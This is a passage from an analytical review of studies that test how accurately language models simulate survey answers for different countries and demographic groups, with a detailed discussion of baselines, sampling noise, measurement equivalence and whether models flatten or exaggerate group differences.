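| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

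For Model 1, the countries' accuracies differ from the mean of 0.70 by 0.04, 0 and 0.04, so the standard deviation is √((0.04² + 0² + 0.04²) / 3) = 0.033 and the index is 0.033 / 0.70 = 0.047. Model 2 has the same gaps between countries but a worse index, because its mean is lower. Model 3 has a perfect index although it is less accurate than Model 1 in every country. Jian and colleagues therefore always report the index together with average accuracy.

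They tested nine open models in this way.

| Model | Average accuracy | Equality index | Gap between best and worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.049 | 0.140 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.029 | 0.096 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.043 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.036 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.045 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
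| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.045 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.053 | 0.111 |

None of these accuracy figures is good. If a group splits evenly on a yes-or-no question and a model predicts that everyone says yes, the model still scores 0.69, and only GLM-4-9B averages higher.

GLM-4-9B has the highest average accuracy but also the widest gap between its best and worst countries. ChatGLM3-6B, an older and smaller model from the same family, is the most even, with the lowest index. Size didn't help much with evenness. Llama-3-70B is no more even than Llama-3-8B, and the largest Qwen model has the highest index of all nine models.

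Jian and colleagues also combine the two qualities into one score, the square root of the average JS divergence times the index, where lower is better. ChatGLM3-6B ranks first with 0.096, ahead of GLM-4-9B with 0.113. That ranking is open to question, because GLM-4-9B is more accurate in its worst country than ChatGLM3-6B is in its own. Their accuracies there are about 0.66 and 0.62, calculated from the gaps in the table and the published ratios between worst and best country. A researcher who wants to compare countries may prefer ChatGLM3-6B, the more even model, because uneven errors distort comparisons. Someone who wants the best available estimate for each country would choose GLM-4-9B.

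The ranking of models by evenness is also fairly sensitive to weighting. When the researchers gave equal weight to every item instead of every subject area, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.57. For the ranking of countries, the correlation was 0.94, and that ranking also stayed nearly the same when they left out any one subject area. The evidence is therefore much clearer on which countries these models simulate badly than on which model simulates countries most evenly.

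### Which countries come off badly

Models were most accurate for countries in North America and Europe and for Australia, and less accurate for regions such as the Middle East, including Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For each model, Jian and colleagues ranked countries by accuracy and compared that ranking with the countries' rankings on several national statistics. They corrected for the large number of comparisons, since a few would otherwise look significant by chance.

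Most models were more accurate for countries with a higher income per person, more internet users and a better score on the Global Innovation Index, a yearly comparison of countries' capacity for innovation. The link with income was particularly clear for GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model. Almost all models were also more accurate for countries that scored higher on the World Bank's governance indicators, which include the rule of law and control of corruption.

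The cultural statistics came from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six dimensions. Most models did worse on countries with high "power distance", where people accept large inequalities of power. They did better on countries that score high on individualism and on indulgence (how freely people may enjoy themselves). The other three dimensions were less strongly linked to how well models did.

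These statistics are closely related. Rich countries tend to have more people online, more effective governments and more individualistic cultures, so the correlations may all reflect one underlying difference. Jian and colleagues treat the correlations as associations, not causes. They hypothesize that data scarcity is a central reason models simulate some countries worse, because countries with less internet access produce less text and models learn less about them. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much text about each country the models had learned from. English prompts may also have put some countries at a disadvantage, and some populations' answers may simply be harder to predict.

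### One answer for two countries

Jian and colleagues looked more closely at the United States and Iraq, using GLM-4-9B. On one item, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely. The model's estimate was around 40% for both countries.

The same prediction can thus be much more accurate for one country than for another. If answers are grouped into "trust completely" and everything else, the model's prediction of 40% for both countries has a JS divergence of 0.03 from the American answers and 0.28 from the Iraqi ones, which gives an accuracy of 0.97 for the United States and 0.72 for Iraq.

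The researchers read this as a pull towards the United States, whose views are probably far more common in the training text. On more than half of the items, the simulated Iraqi answers were closer to Americans' real answers than to Iraqis', most visibly where the two countries differ a lot. The family item supports a weaker conclusion, because 40% is below the true share in both countries. The model failed to distinguish Iraqis from Americans on that item and was just less wrong about Americans. The comparison also covers only one model and one pair of countries, chosen from opposite ends of the ranking.

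### The same test on ISSP data

To check that the results didn't depend on the WVS, Jian and colleagues repeated the test with four ISSP questionnaires from 2020 to 2023, on the environment, health, gender and national identity. Only 20 countries took part in all four. More than half are in Europe, and none is in Latin America.

Average accuracy ranged from 0.470 to 0.737 and the equality index from 0.031 to 0.053, much as before. GLM-4-9B was again the most accurate model, but Mistral-7B was the most even, with the lowest index. ChatGLM3-6B fell from first to fourth in evenness, which again suggests that this ranking depends on the items and countries tested.

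The repeat confirms that accuracy also differs between countries on a second survey with different topics. It is much weaker evidence about why they differ, because its 20 countries are mostly European and leave out many of the places where the models did worst on the WVS.

### A weaker pattern within Europe

Wang cites two earlier studies that also found models do better on Western and English-speaking countries. One used a single environmental item in six countries, and the other covered only well-being. In his own test of two small models on 30 countries in the European Social Survey, regional differences were weak, although one might expect models to do better on western countries than eastern ones.

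Which countries a model simulates worst depends on how one measures the fit. Wang first correlated each country's 42 average answers with the model's averages for the same items. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the correlation ranged from 0.69 in Bulgaria to 0.91 in Finland, which suggests that the model fits the richer country better. He then measured how far the model's averages were from the real ones, as a share of each scale's length. This error was between 0.16 and 0.22 in every country, and several Western European countries moved into the group with larger errors.

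Qwen and Llama tended to have larger errors on the same countries (their errors by country correlated at 0.76), so the differences between countries aren't just random. But the range of errors is narrow, and Wang concludes that it is too narrow to pick out the countries a model simulates reliably. For predictions of individuals, too, the item mattered more than the country.

The European results don't contradict those of Jian and colleagues. The countries where their models did worst, such as Egypt and Iraq, aren't in the European survey, and a relation that is clear worldwide can be hard to see within one fairly prosperous region. The European test also compared average answers, not whole answer distributions. It does show, however, that a model isn't always more reliable for a Western country than for an Eastern one.

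### Women and men, young and old

Wang and colleagues split their SocioBench scores by two personal attributes, sex and age. On citizenship, the seven models averaged 43.0% accuracy for women and 41.9% for men. They were also about 1.4 points more accurate for women on both family and the environment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the training text may associate female roles with clearer patterns in certain subjects. They didn't test this, and any explanation would also have to account for the models' slightly higher accuracy for men on national identity, health and social inequality. GPT-4o was more accurate for women on six topics and for men on four, and its average accuracy over all ten was 38.6% for women and 38.4% for men. Researchers who use these models have little reason to worry that they reproduce one sex's answers much less accurately than the other's, at least when the data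 are pooled from many countries.

Models simulated older people somewhat better than younger ones. On the role of government and social networks, the average was 37.5% for people aged 56 to 65 and 37.9% for those over 65, higher than for groups such as 18 to 25 or 36 to 45. Wang and colleagues suggest that these subjects may be more closely associated with older people, or that older people may have more settled social networks and political habits, which would make their answers easier to predict.

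GPT-4o shows the same tendency on citizenship and family, but not on the environment.

| Age | Citizenship | Family | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 44.0% | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| 26–35 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 36.9% |
| 36–45 | 43.7% | 38.5% | 36.9% |
| 46–55 | 43.6% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 56–65 | 45.2% | 40.2% | 37.3% |
| 66 and over | 46.0% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

The largest difference in the table is 3.6 points, on family. People in their late twenties and early thirties are often starting families, which might make their views on family life harder to predict from a profile, but this is only a guess.

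Some of the detailed scores may be unreliable. Each of four Qwen models has the same health scores for people aged 56 to 65 as for Oceania, down to the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Education, income and ethnicity in the United States

A lower score for a group doesn't show whether the persona prompt helped or hurt that group's results. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested this with American respondents from the WVS. They put 31 items to two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, once without a description of the respondent and once with one covering up to eight attributes, including age, education, job, income, religion and ethnicity. With about 2,350 respondents, this gave more than 70,000 respondent-item pairs per model.

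Overall, the persona made almost no difference to individual accuracy, which went from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen. Blind guessing would score 27.3%.

| Group | Respondents | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education | 45 | 32.9% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Middle education | 1,127 | 35.8% | 35.8% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
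| Higher education | 1,148 | 38.4% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Low income | 506 | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% |
| High income | 199 | 37.1% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| Black | 206 | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Hispanic | 446 | 35.5% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| White | 1,495 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% |

When the models are given no persona, the scores only measure how closely each group's opinions match the models' default answers. Both models' defaults match educated and white Americans best. Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar slant towards educated people in some older OpenAI models.

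The persona narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The gap between respondents with higher and lower education shrank from 5.5 points to 1.3 for Llama and from 7.6 to 5.2 for Qwen. The gap between white and Black respondents shrank by about a point in each model but was still 3.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen.

Taday Morocho and colleagues are more pessimistic, warning that persona prompts can shift errors from one group to another and that small, under-represented groups suffer the largest distortions. In their results, Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39.2% to 30.6%, and Qwen's for 27 Buddhists fell from 40.9% to 38.3%. But accuracy for small groups sometimes rose. Qwen's accuracy for 15 Orthodox Christians increased from 32.8% to 37.1%, and Llama's improved slightly for the same 27 Buddhists.

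Scores for groups of this size vary a lot by chance, as Taday Morocho and colleagues acknowledge. They compared exact matches with and without a persona for more than 40 groups in each model. Only two differences were statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level, although chance alone could be expected to produce about nine. The data therefore give little support to the idea that personas systematically harm minorities. They do suggest that an unchanged overall score can hide changes in either direction for particular groups, so a researcher studying one of those groups would need to check its scores separately.

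Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. The study also ran each prompt only once, so it can't separate the effect of the persona from random variation between runs.

### Religion and combined attributes in Singapore

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups within Singapore, which has several large ethnic and religious communities. They used 214 items and 2,012 respondents from the WVS and formed 98 groups of at least 30 people, each defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. The model had to take on the role of a typical Singaporean from the group and give the group's most common answer. This test doesn't measure how well the model predicts individual answers or the group's full distribution of answers, and it leaves out members who hold minority views.

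The table shows average results for seven open models with up to about eight billion parameters, before any extra training. The last column shows how far the models' answers were from the group's most common answer, as a share of the scale's length, so lower is better.

| Group | Most common answer correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 44.5% | 0.282 |
| Men | 44.8% | 0.277 |
| Aged 16–24 | 47.5% | 0.246 |
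| Aged 35–44 | 43.3% | 0.281 |
| Aged 65 and over | 45.1% | 0.289 |
| Malay | 41.1% | 0.307 |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 0.279 |
| South Asian | 44.6% | 0.288 |
| Buddhist | 43.4% | 0.280 |
| Muslim | 45.1% | 0.279 |
| Hindu | 45.9% | 0.272 |
| No religion | 46.9% | 0.255 |
| Roman Catholic | 47.4% | 0.256 |
| Protestant | 50.7% | 0.242 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that models simulate young, male, Chinese and Christian personas better, and older people and the Malay and Indian minorities worse, but some of these differences are much better supported than others. The advantage for young people and Christians is clear in both the share of correct answers and the average error. The advantage for men is 0.3 points. Models have a slightly higher share of correct answers for South Asians than for Chinese Singaporeans, but a larger average error. The same is true for people over 65 compared with those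 aged 35 to 44, so which of these two age groups the models simulate worst depends on the measure.

In the Singapore study, models simulated young people better than any other age group, whereas in SocioBench they tended to do better on older people. The studies used different models, items and targets, and the effect of age may well differ between Singapore and the ISSP's mix of countries, so neither result is a safe basis for generalizing about age.

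The researchers attribute the gaps to the mix of text the models were trained on. The size of each community in Singapore doesn't explain them, since the models did 7 points better on Protestants than on Buddhists even though the sample has 347 Protestants and 525 Buddhists. If training text is the reason, the imbalance would have to be in text from the wider world, perhaps because so much English writing comes from Christian or formerly Christian countries.

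Accuracy varies more between groups defined by two attributes, such as age and ethnicity, than between groups defined by one. The models predicted the most common answer of Malays aged 35 to 44 in 38.1% of cases and that of Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24 in 48.9%. The ethnic and gender gaps also change with age. The models did almost seven percentage points better on Chinese Singaporeans than on Malays among people aged 35 to 44, but less than one point better among those aged 45 to 54. They did four points better on men than on women among people aged 25 to 34, but slightly better on women among those aged 16 to 24.

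Splitting ethnicity by religion also shows that the models' higher scores for Chinese respondents come mostly from Protestants and people without a religion. The models scored 49.4% for Chinese Protestants but only 44.4% for Chinese Buddhists, about the same as for Malay Muslims (44.0%) and Indian Hindus (44.3%).

Larger models were more accurate but only slightly more consistent across groups. For the 48 groups that combine age with ethnicity, age with religion, or ethnicity with religion, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified the most common answer in 57.4% of cases, while the seven open models averaged 45.0%. GPT-4.1's score for its worst group was on average 19% below its score for its best, compared with 24% for the open models and 30% for GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model.

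Some of these gaps are about as large as the effect of adding a single word to the prompt. Of the 236 Malays in the sample, 227 are Muslims, so "Malay" and "Malay Muslim" describe almost the same people. Yet the open models scored 41.1% when the prompt gave only the ethnicity and 44.0% when it added the religion. That 2.9-point difference is close to the 3.0-point gap between Malays and Chinese Singaporeans.

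## When does an accuracy gap show a fault in the model?

A model can be less accurate for one group than another without having a fault. The group may be harder for anyone to predict, the sample may be too small, or the survey may have worked differently in that country. None of the studies reporting gaps between countries or continents rules out all three explanations.

### Some groups are harder to predict

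Suppose an item has three options. Group A's answers split 70/20/10 and group B's split 40/35/25.

| Predictor | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the group's most common answer | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Draws at random from the group's true distribution | 54% | 34.5% | 19.5 points |
| Guesses blindly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

The first two predictors use perfect information about both groups' opinions, but they do much better on group A only because its members agree with each other more. Blind guessing does equally well on both groups, so subtracting its score from a model's does not change the gap.

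Comparing each group's score with a baseline fitted to that group helps show whether an accuracy gap reflects a fault in the model. Suppose a model scores 55% for group A and 38% for group B, so that it looks 17 points worse on B. Giving everyone in a group that group's most common answer would have scored 70% for A and 40% for B. The model falls 15 points short of this baseline for A and only two points short for B, so the evidence of a fault is stronger for A.

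A good baseline should use the same profile as the model, because profiles are more informative in some places than in others. In the 2018 religion survey, for example, South Africans chose their affiliation from a list with 23 Christian denominations, according to GESIS. The baseline must also be trained and scored on different people, or it will look better than it is.

No published study has adjusted a gap between countries or continents in this way. Wang and colleagues give no baseline for any group. Chen and colleagues built the right kind of baseline, a demographic lookup that starts from the respondent's country, but they report the models' shortfall only for all 63 countries together. Their code and data are public, so anyone could calculate the shortfall by country, but the estimates would be too noisy to use. The 1,458 WVS test cases average about 23 per country, so the standard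 error of a single country's accuracy is about nine percentage points.

The Singapore study by Tan and colleagues avoids part of the problem because its models had to name each group's most common answer, so a perfect predictor would score 100% for every group. But when a small group is divided, the most common answer in the sample may not be the most common in the group. If a community's true split is 40/35/25 and the survey reached 30 of its members, the sample will give the wrong answer more than a third of the time.

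### Distribution scores have a different bias

Jian and colleagues measure "accuracy" as 1 minus the JS divergence, so a model that reproduces both groups' answer distributions exactly gets a perfect score for both. Imperfect models still score higher for one group than the other, depending on how they spread their answers.

| Model's answers for both groups | Score for A (70/20/10) | Score for B (40/35/25) |
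|---|---|---|
| The group's true distribution | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An even split | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Everyone picks the first option | 0.83 | 0.60 |

A model that always spreads its answers across the options scores higher on a group whose members disagree, while a model that always concentrates them on one option scores higher on a group whose members agree. Neither model has learned anything about either group, so such a gap is not evidence that a model has learned more about one of them. The gap still reflects an error, because the model could have scored 1.00 on both groups.

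On the item about trusting one's family, GLM-4-9B gave similar estimates for Iraq and the United States. Nearly all Iraqis gave the same answer, so Iraq would be the easier country if scored by exact matching, yet the model did much worse on it. Unequal difficulty can't explain that, since it wouldn't cause a model to misstate the percentages. The model's error on this item is real, though part of the gap between the two countries may come from its tendency to hedge.

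Jian and colleagues checked whether countries with more varied opinions are harder to simulate. They measured how much the answers of comparable groups within a country, such as younger and older women, differ, and correlated this with the model's accuracy for the country. The correlations for the nine models ranged from −0.40 to 0.23, with a median of 0.13, so differences between groups don't explain the accuracy gaps. But what matters in the example above is how much individuals differ, which their measure doesn't capture. A country in which every group splits 40/35/25 would count as perfectly uniform on their measure, even though each person's answer would be hard to predict.

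### Seventeen South Africans

GPT-4o's accuracy for the 15 South Africans in SocioBench's citizenship sample has a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the standard error of their average is 7.9/√15, or about two points. The same calculation is possible for the two topics with the widest gaps if countries contributed about equally to the sample of 500, as they did for citizenship.

| Topic | Africans in sample | GPT-4o's gap, Europe minus Africa | Approximate 95% interval |
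|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 15 | 4.4 points | 0 to 9 |
| Religion | about 17 | 8.1 points | 3 to 14 |
| Social inequality | about 20 | 8.2 points | 4 to 13 |

The gaps on religion and inequality are probably not flukes of sampling, but their size is very uncertain.

The Africans in these two samples are all South Africans as well. GESIS's *ISSP 2018 "Religion IV"* lists no other African country in the main data file. GESIS left out Tunisia's data because the fieldwork there used quota sampling. South Africa is also the only African country in GESIS's *ISSP 2019 "Social Inequality V"*, and it ran the two questionnaires together, between November 2018 and April 2019. The two widest gaps therefore rest on a single round of fieldwork in one country, and anything unusual in that fieldwork could have affected both.

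All seven models did worse on Africans' answers about religion, but that adds little evidence of a fault in the models, because they all answered for the same 17 or so people. If those people happened to be hard to predict, all seven would have done worse. Testing the same models on another 200 South Africans would be much more useful than testing an eighth model on the same people.

Jian and colleagues have a better basis for conclusions about Africa because their WVS data include eight African countries: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. South Africa isn't among them, so the two benchmarks' evidence about Africa doesn't overlap.

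Small samples also affect the study's scores, because some demographic groups have only just over ten respondents. If a group is evenly split among four options and the survey reached 11 of its members, a model that gives the true split will still have an average JS divergence of about 0.06 from the survey's figures. With 100 respondents, that falls to about 0.005. National samples range from 1,000 people in Chile to 4,018 in Canada, and Iraq has 1,200, so this noise raises Iraq's divergence more than Canada's. But if a typical group has 30 respondents in Iraq and 100 in Canada, the difference on a four-option item is only about 0.01. The models' best and worst countries are 0.10 to 0.14 apart, so sample size probably explains a small part of the gap.

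### What a significance test can show

Wang and colleagues compared the continents with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce. They were right to treat each person, rather than each answer, as one observation, because one person's 59 answers about religion are not independent of each other.

A significant result of this kind means that at least one continent's average differs from the others, but it doesn't show which one or why. It applies only to the countries in the sample, because the test treats respondents as random draws but not countries. With South Africa as the only African country, there is no way to tell whether a difference is between Africa and Europe or only between South Africa and Europe.

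Suppose a model's accuracy varies between the countries of a continent with a standard deviation of τ, and between people within a country with a standard deviation of σ. With *n* people spread over *k* randomly chosen countries, the standard error of the continent's average is

√(τ²/*k* + σ²/*n*)

If τ is five points and σ is ten, 17 people from one country give a standard error of 5.6 points. Testing all of the roughly 2,700 South Africans in the survey would only reduce it to 5.0, while testing 17 people from each of six countries would reduce it to 2.3. A single country isn't enough to estimate τ, so the value of five points is an assumption.

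The questions are a sample too. A different set of 59 questions about religion might give a wider or narrower gap, and a test over respondents doesn't account for that either.

Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If a model were equally accurate for 40 groups and a researcher tested each one at the 5% level, two would look significant on average. If the tests were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Picking out the most striking topics and then testing them has much the same effect, because the researcher has already made the other comparisons by eye.

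Jian and colleagues handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*-th with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and declares significant every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.020 and 0.040. All four would pass an ordinary 5% test, but their thresholds under the procedure are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so only the first two are significant.

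### When the survey itself differs between countries

Both sides of the comparison can vary from country to country, since the human answers also depend on how the survey was done.

Translation is the most obvious difference. South Africans could answer the religion questionnaire in seven languages, including Zulu, Xhosa and Afrikaans, while SocioBench gives the model an English version. Answer options can also change. On one citizenship item, Venezuelans could choose "I agree" where the standard scale has "strongly agree", so the same code stands for a milder opinion in Venezuela. To test whether translation causes a gap, researchers could give the model the questionnaire respondents saw and check whether the gap shrinks.

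People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In 1995, the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of rating scales more often than North American students, and that students in the United States were the most likely to choose the extremes. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries support a proposal. In the first, 40% strongly agree and 20% agree, and in the second, 10% strongly agree and 50% agree. A model that answers "strongly agree" for everyone matches 40% of people in the first country and 10% in the second. If we merge the two kinds of agreement, it matches 60% in both. A gap that disappears when answers are merged reflects how people use the scale, not what they think. It is a fault in the model if the aim is to predict survey answers, but not if the aim is to test whether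 the model can predict which side people are on.

People sometimes adjust their survey answers to fit what they think they ought to say. The sociologist Philip Brenner (2011) compared survey reports of church attendance with time-use diaries and found that Americans overstated their attendance much more than Europeans did. A model that had learned how often Americans actually go to church would therefore be scored as inaccurate when compared with their survey answers. An accuracy gap that appears only on sensitive questions may come from this kind of misreporting.

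How people take part matters for the same reason, as many find it easier to give an unflattering answer on a screen than to an interviewer. The Swiss survey that carried the ISSP questionnaire in 2019 included people who answered online, according to SWISSUbase, a Swiss archive of research data. Timing can differ too. South Africa had finished its fieldwork for the "2019" inequality survey by April of that year, but Austria did its fieldwork in 2021 and Venezuela in 2022, after the pandemic had changed many people's circumstances. Comparing only countries that used the same method at about the same time would remove both problems, but would leave fewer countries to compare.

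Survey researchers have a general term, measurement equivalence, for whether a question measures the same thing in the same way in different countries. A simple model of a person's answer is

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + error

If *b* is the same in every country, a stronger attitude moves the answer by the same amount everywhere, so researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as age. To compare averages, they need *a* to be the same as well. Otherwise, people with identical attitudes will give different answers in different countries. Researchers test both conditions by fitting the equation to several questions about the same attitude together. The sociologist Eldad Davidov (2009) did so with questions about nationalism and patriotism from the ISSP's 2003 survey in 34 countries. He found that *b* was the same across the countries but *a* was not, so he advised against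 comparing their averages.

When the second condition fails, a model may place a country's attitudes correctly and still choose the wrong options, because it lacks that country's value of *a*. A baseline fitted to the country's own answers accounts for *a* automatically. The model may therefore do worse than the baseline because it lacks information about local answering habits, local opinion, or both.

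### Weights and missing answers

An accuracy score also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a model is right 45% of the time for older people and 35% for younger people. If older people are 40% of a country's population but 60% of its sample, the model scores 41% instead of 39%. Weights correct for this, but not every country supplies them. GESIS lists weights for 24 of the 33 countries in the main file of the 2018 religion survey. The 2019 Swiss survey had none, on the grounds that everyone had the same chance of selection. But only 38.9% of the people selected took part, and the sample can still be skewed if some kinds of people are more likely to refuse.

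Weighting may not matter much for overall results. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the human answer distributions with the official weights, no item's distribution in either survey changed by a JS divergence of more than 0.0003. But they pooled the WVS countries for this check, so larger shifts in individual countries could have cancelled out.

Dropping answers can do more harm, because it can hide a gap. Jian and colleagues leave out missing and invalid responses, and SocioBench's prompt gives the model no way to say that it can't choose. Suppose 5% of people in one country and 30% in another answer "don't know". If a model gets 40% of the remaining answers right in both countries, the benchmark shows no gap, even though the model correctly predicted the answers of 38% of all respondents in the first country and only 28% in the second. People with less schooling tend to say "don't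 know" more often in surveys, so dropping these answers may hide errors about the groups that researchers worry about. It can also distort the picture of opinion, because a country where 35% say yes, 35% say no and 30% have no view appears to be split 50–50.

Dropping people can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone whose record lacked one of the background details in the prompt. For the American survey, these details included party and political views, so people who decline to state their politics are missing from the results. The simplest remedy is to offer the model a "don't know" option, score it like any other answer, and publish the share of missing answers for each group.

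### What would establish a real deficit

A convincing study would measure how far the model falls short, for each group, of a baseline fitted to other members of that group, and then compare the shortfalls. If a model scored 33% for Ghanaians against a baseline of 41%, and 42% for Germans against a baseline of 45%, its shortfalls would be eight points and three points. Only five points of the nine-point gap in accuracy would then need explaining, and the study should report a confidence interval for that five-point difference.

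Comparing two countries this way wouldn't take many people. Individual accuracy in SocioBench has a standard deviation of about nine points. If individual shortfalls vary by roughly as much, 140 people from each country would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. At 59 items per person, that is 8,260 prompts per country. A claim about Africa would need several African countries, and the data for religion already exist. People in Algeria, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria also answered the ISSP's 2018 questionnaire, and GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme* page offers a file that merges their answers with the main data set.

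The researchers would have to choose the groups and topics before seeing any scores. They would also need to repeat the comparison with translated prompts and merged answer options, to see how much of the shortfall comes from wording and from habits in using the answer scale. If a shortfall remained, the direction of the errors would help to explain it. A model that only lacked information about Ghana might spread its answers too evenly or miss in no consistent direction. If its answers for Ghanaians were consistently close to Americans' answers, especially on items where the two countries differ most, that would be evidence that it was substituting American answers for Ghanaian ones. Jian and colleagues reported this pattern for Iraq, but without a baseline for either country.

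## Do models flatten the differences between groups or exaggerate them?

A model that gives Ghanaians the answers of Americans flattens the difference between the two countries. Other models seem to exaggerate the differences between groups. Findings conflict partly because "flatten" can mean either that the members of a group agree too much with each other or that the averages of different groups are too close together. Simulated members of a group nearly always agree too much. Whether the group averages are too close or too far apart depends on the model and on how researchers measure the difference.

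### Too little variety inside groups

In a 2023 test that Wang cites as evidence of flattening, political scientists gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the ANES, the American voter survey, and had it rate parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its ratings were fairly close to the real ones on average but varied less. Real party supporters rated their own party an average of 55 points warmer than the other party, with a standard deviation of 31. Among the simulated supporters, the average gap was slightly larger, at 60 points, but the standard deviation was only about half as large, at 16.

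An error like this can lead researchers to plan a study with far too few participants. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT's answers would conclude that 33 party supporters are enough to detect the growth in the gap since 2012, but a calculation from the real data gives a sample almost ten times as large.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They found that models flatten groups, giving too little variety among their members, and misportray them. When told to answer as a member of a group, a model sometimes gave answers closer to what outsiders say about that group than to what its members say. Wang and colleagues argue that this follows from how developers train models, so newer models trained the same way should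 have the same problem. Powdthavee's results for life satisfaction are consistent with that prediction, since answers from all six of his 2026 models varied less than people's.

Wang's study of 30 European countries measured how much answers vary within and between countries. For each item, he divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means they vary equally. Within countries, Qwen's ratio was between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on how he averaged over items and countries. For the differences between country averages, the median ratio was only 0.28. If two countries' real averages are two points apart on a scale, we would expect the model's averages to be about 0.6 points apart.

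Qwen's answers had almost no relation to those of the individuals it simulated, so their low variation can't be excused on the grounds that good guesses also vary less than real answers. Describing each person did little to separate the countries either. The ratio between countries was 0.22 with only the country's name in the prompt and 0.28 with the full profile of 20 facts.

### How much of an answer does the group explain?

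Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about group differences. They measured the share of variation explained (η², or eta-squared), which is the variation between group averages divided by the total variation in answers. A share of 0 means knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer, and a share of 1 means the group determines the answer.

Suppose three left-wing people answer 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, and three right-wing people answer 3, 4 and 5. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. If we replace each answer with its group's average (2 for the left, 4 for the right), the squared distances add up to 6. Being left-wing or right-wing therefore explains 6/10, or 60%, of the variation.

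Now suppose a model answers 2 for every left-wing person and 4 for every right-wing person. Political side explains 100% of the variation in its answers. Chen and colleagues subtract the human share from the model's share to get what they call a stereotyping index:

index = η²(model) − η²(people)

Here the index is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. A positive index means that group membership predicts a person's answer better in the model's responses than it does among real people. It doesn't necessarily mean that the group averages are too far apart, since the model has both exactly right here.

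The largest errors come from models linking Americans' answers too strongly to their politics. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On whether men should be the earners and women should look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60–69% in the models'.

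The table gives each model's median index over all the combinations of item and grouping that Chen and colleagues could calculate.

| Model | GSS, single answers | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answers | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | too few usable replies |
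| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

Every median is positive, and most are far smaller than the error on banks. Sonnet, the more capable Claude model, has a higher index than Haiku in all four columns, as does the larger Llama than the smaller one in every column where they can be compared. Greater capability evidently doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse.

With single answers, Sonnet's index was significantly above zero in 31 of 32 WVS comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe all 32 as comparisons between countries, but 16 items allow only 16 such comparisons, so the rest must use a second grouping.

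### An advantage that comes from small samples

The human shares come from the full data files, but the models' shares come from only about 100 people per item. That inflates the index, because the averages of small groups differ by chance even when the groups don't. If answers have nothing to do with group membership, *n* people in *k* groups will still produce an average share explained of

(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

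For the American items, about 99 people per item fall into seven political groups, so chance alone gives 6/98, or about 6%. That is far below the 67% on confidence in banks, so the exaggeration there is certainly real. But 6% is about as large as many of the medians in the table, and the small Llama's index of 0.026 could easily come from chance.

The problem is much worse for countries. The WVS sample has about 91 people per item from 63 countries, or fewer than two per country. Random answers would give an average share of 62/90, or 69%. The published medians are well below that, perhaps because they combine countries with another grouping or leave out the smallest countries. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for chance. Their confidence intervals don't correct for it either, because resampling the same few people reproduces the same inflated differences.

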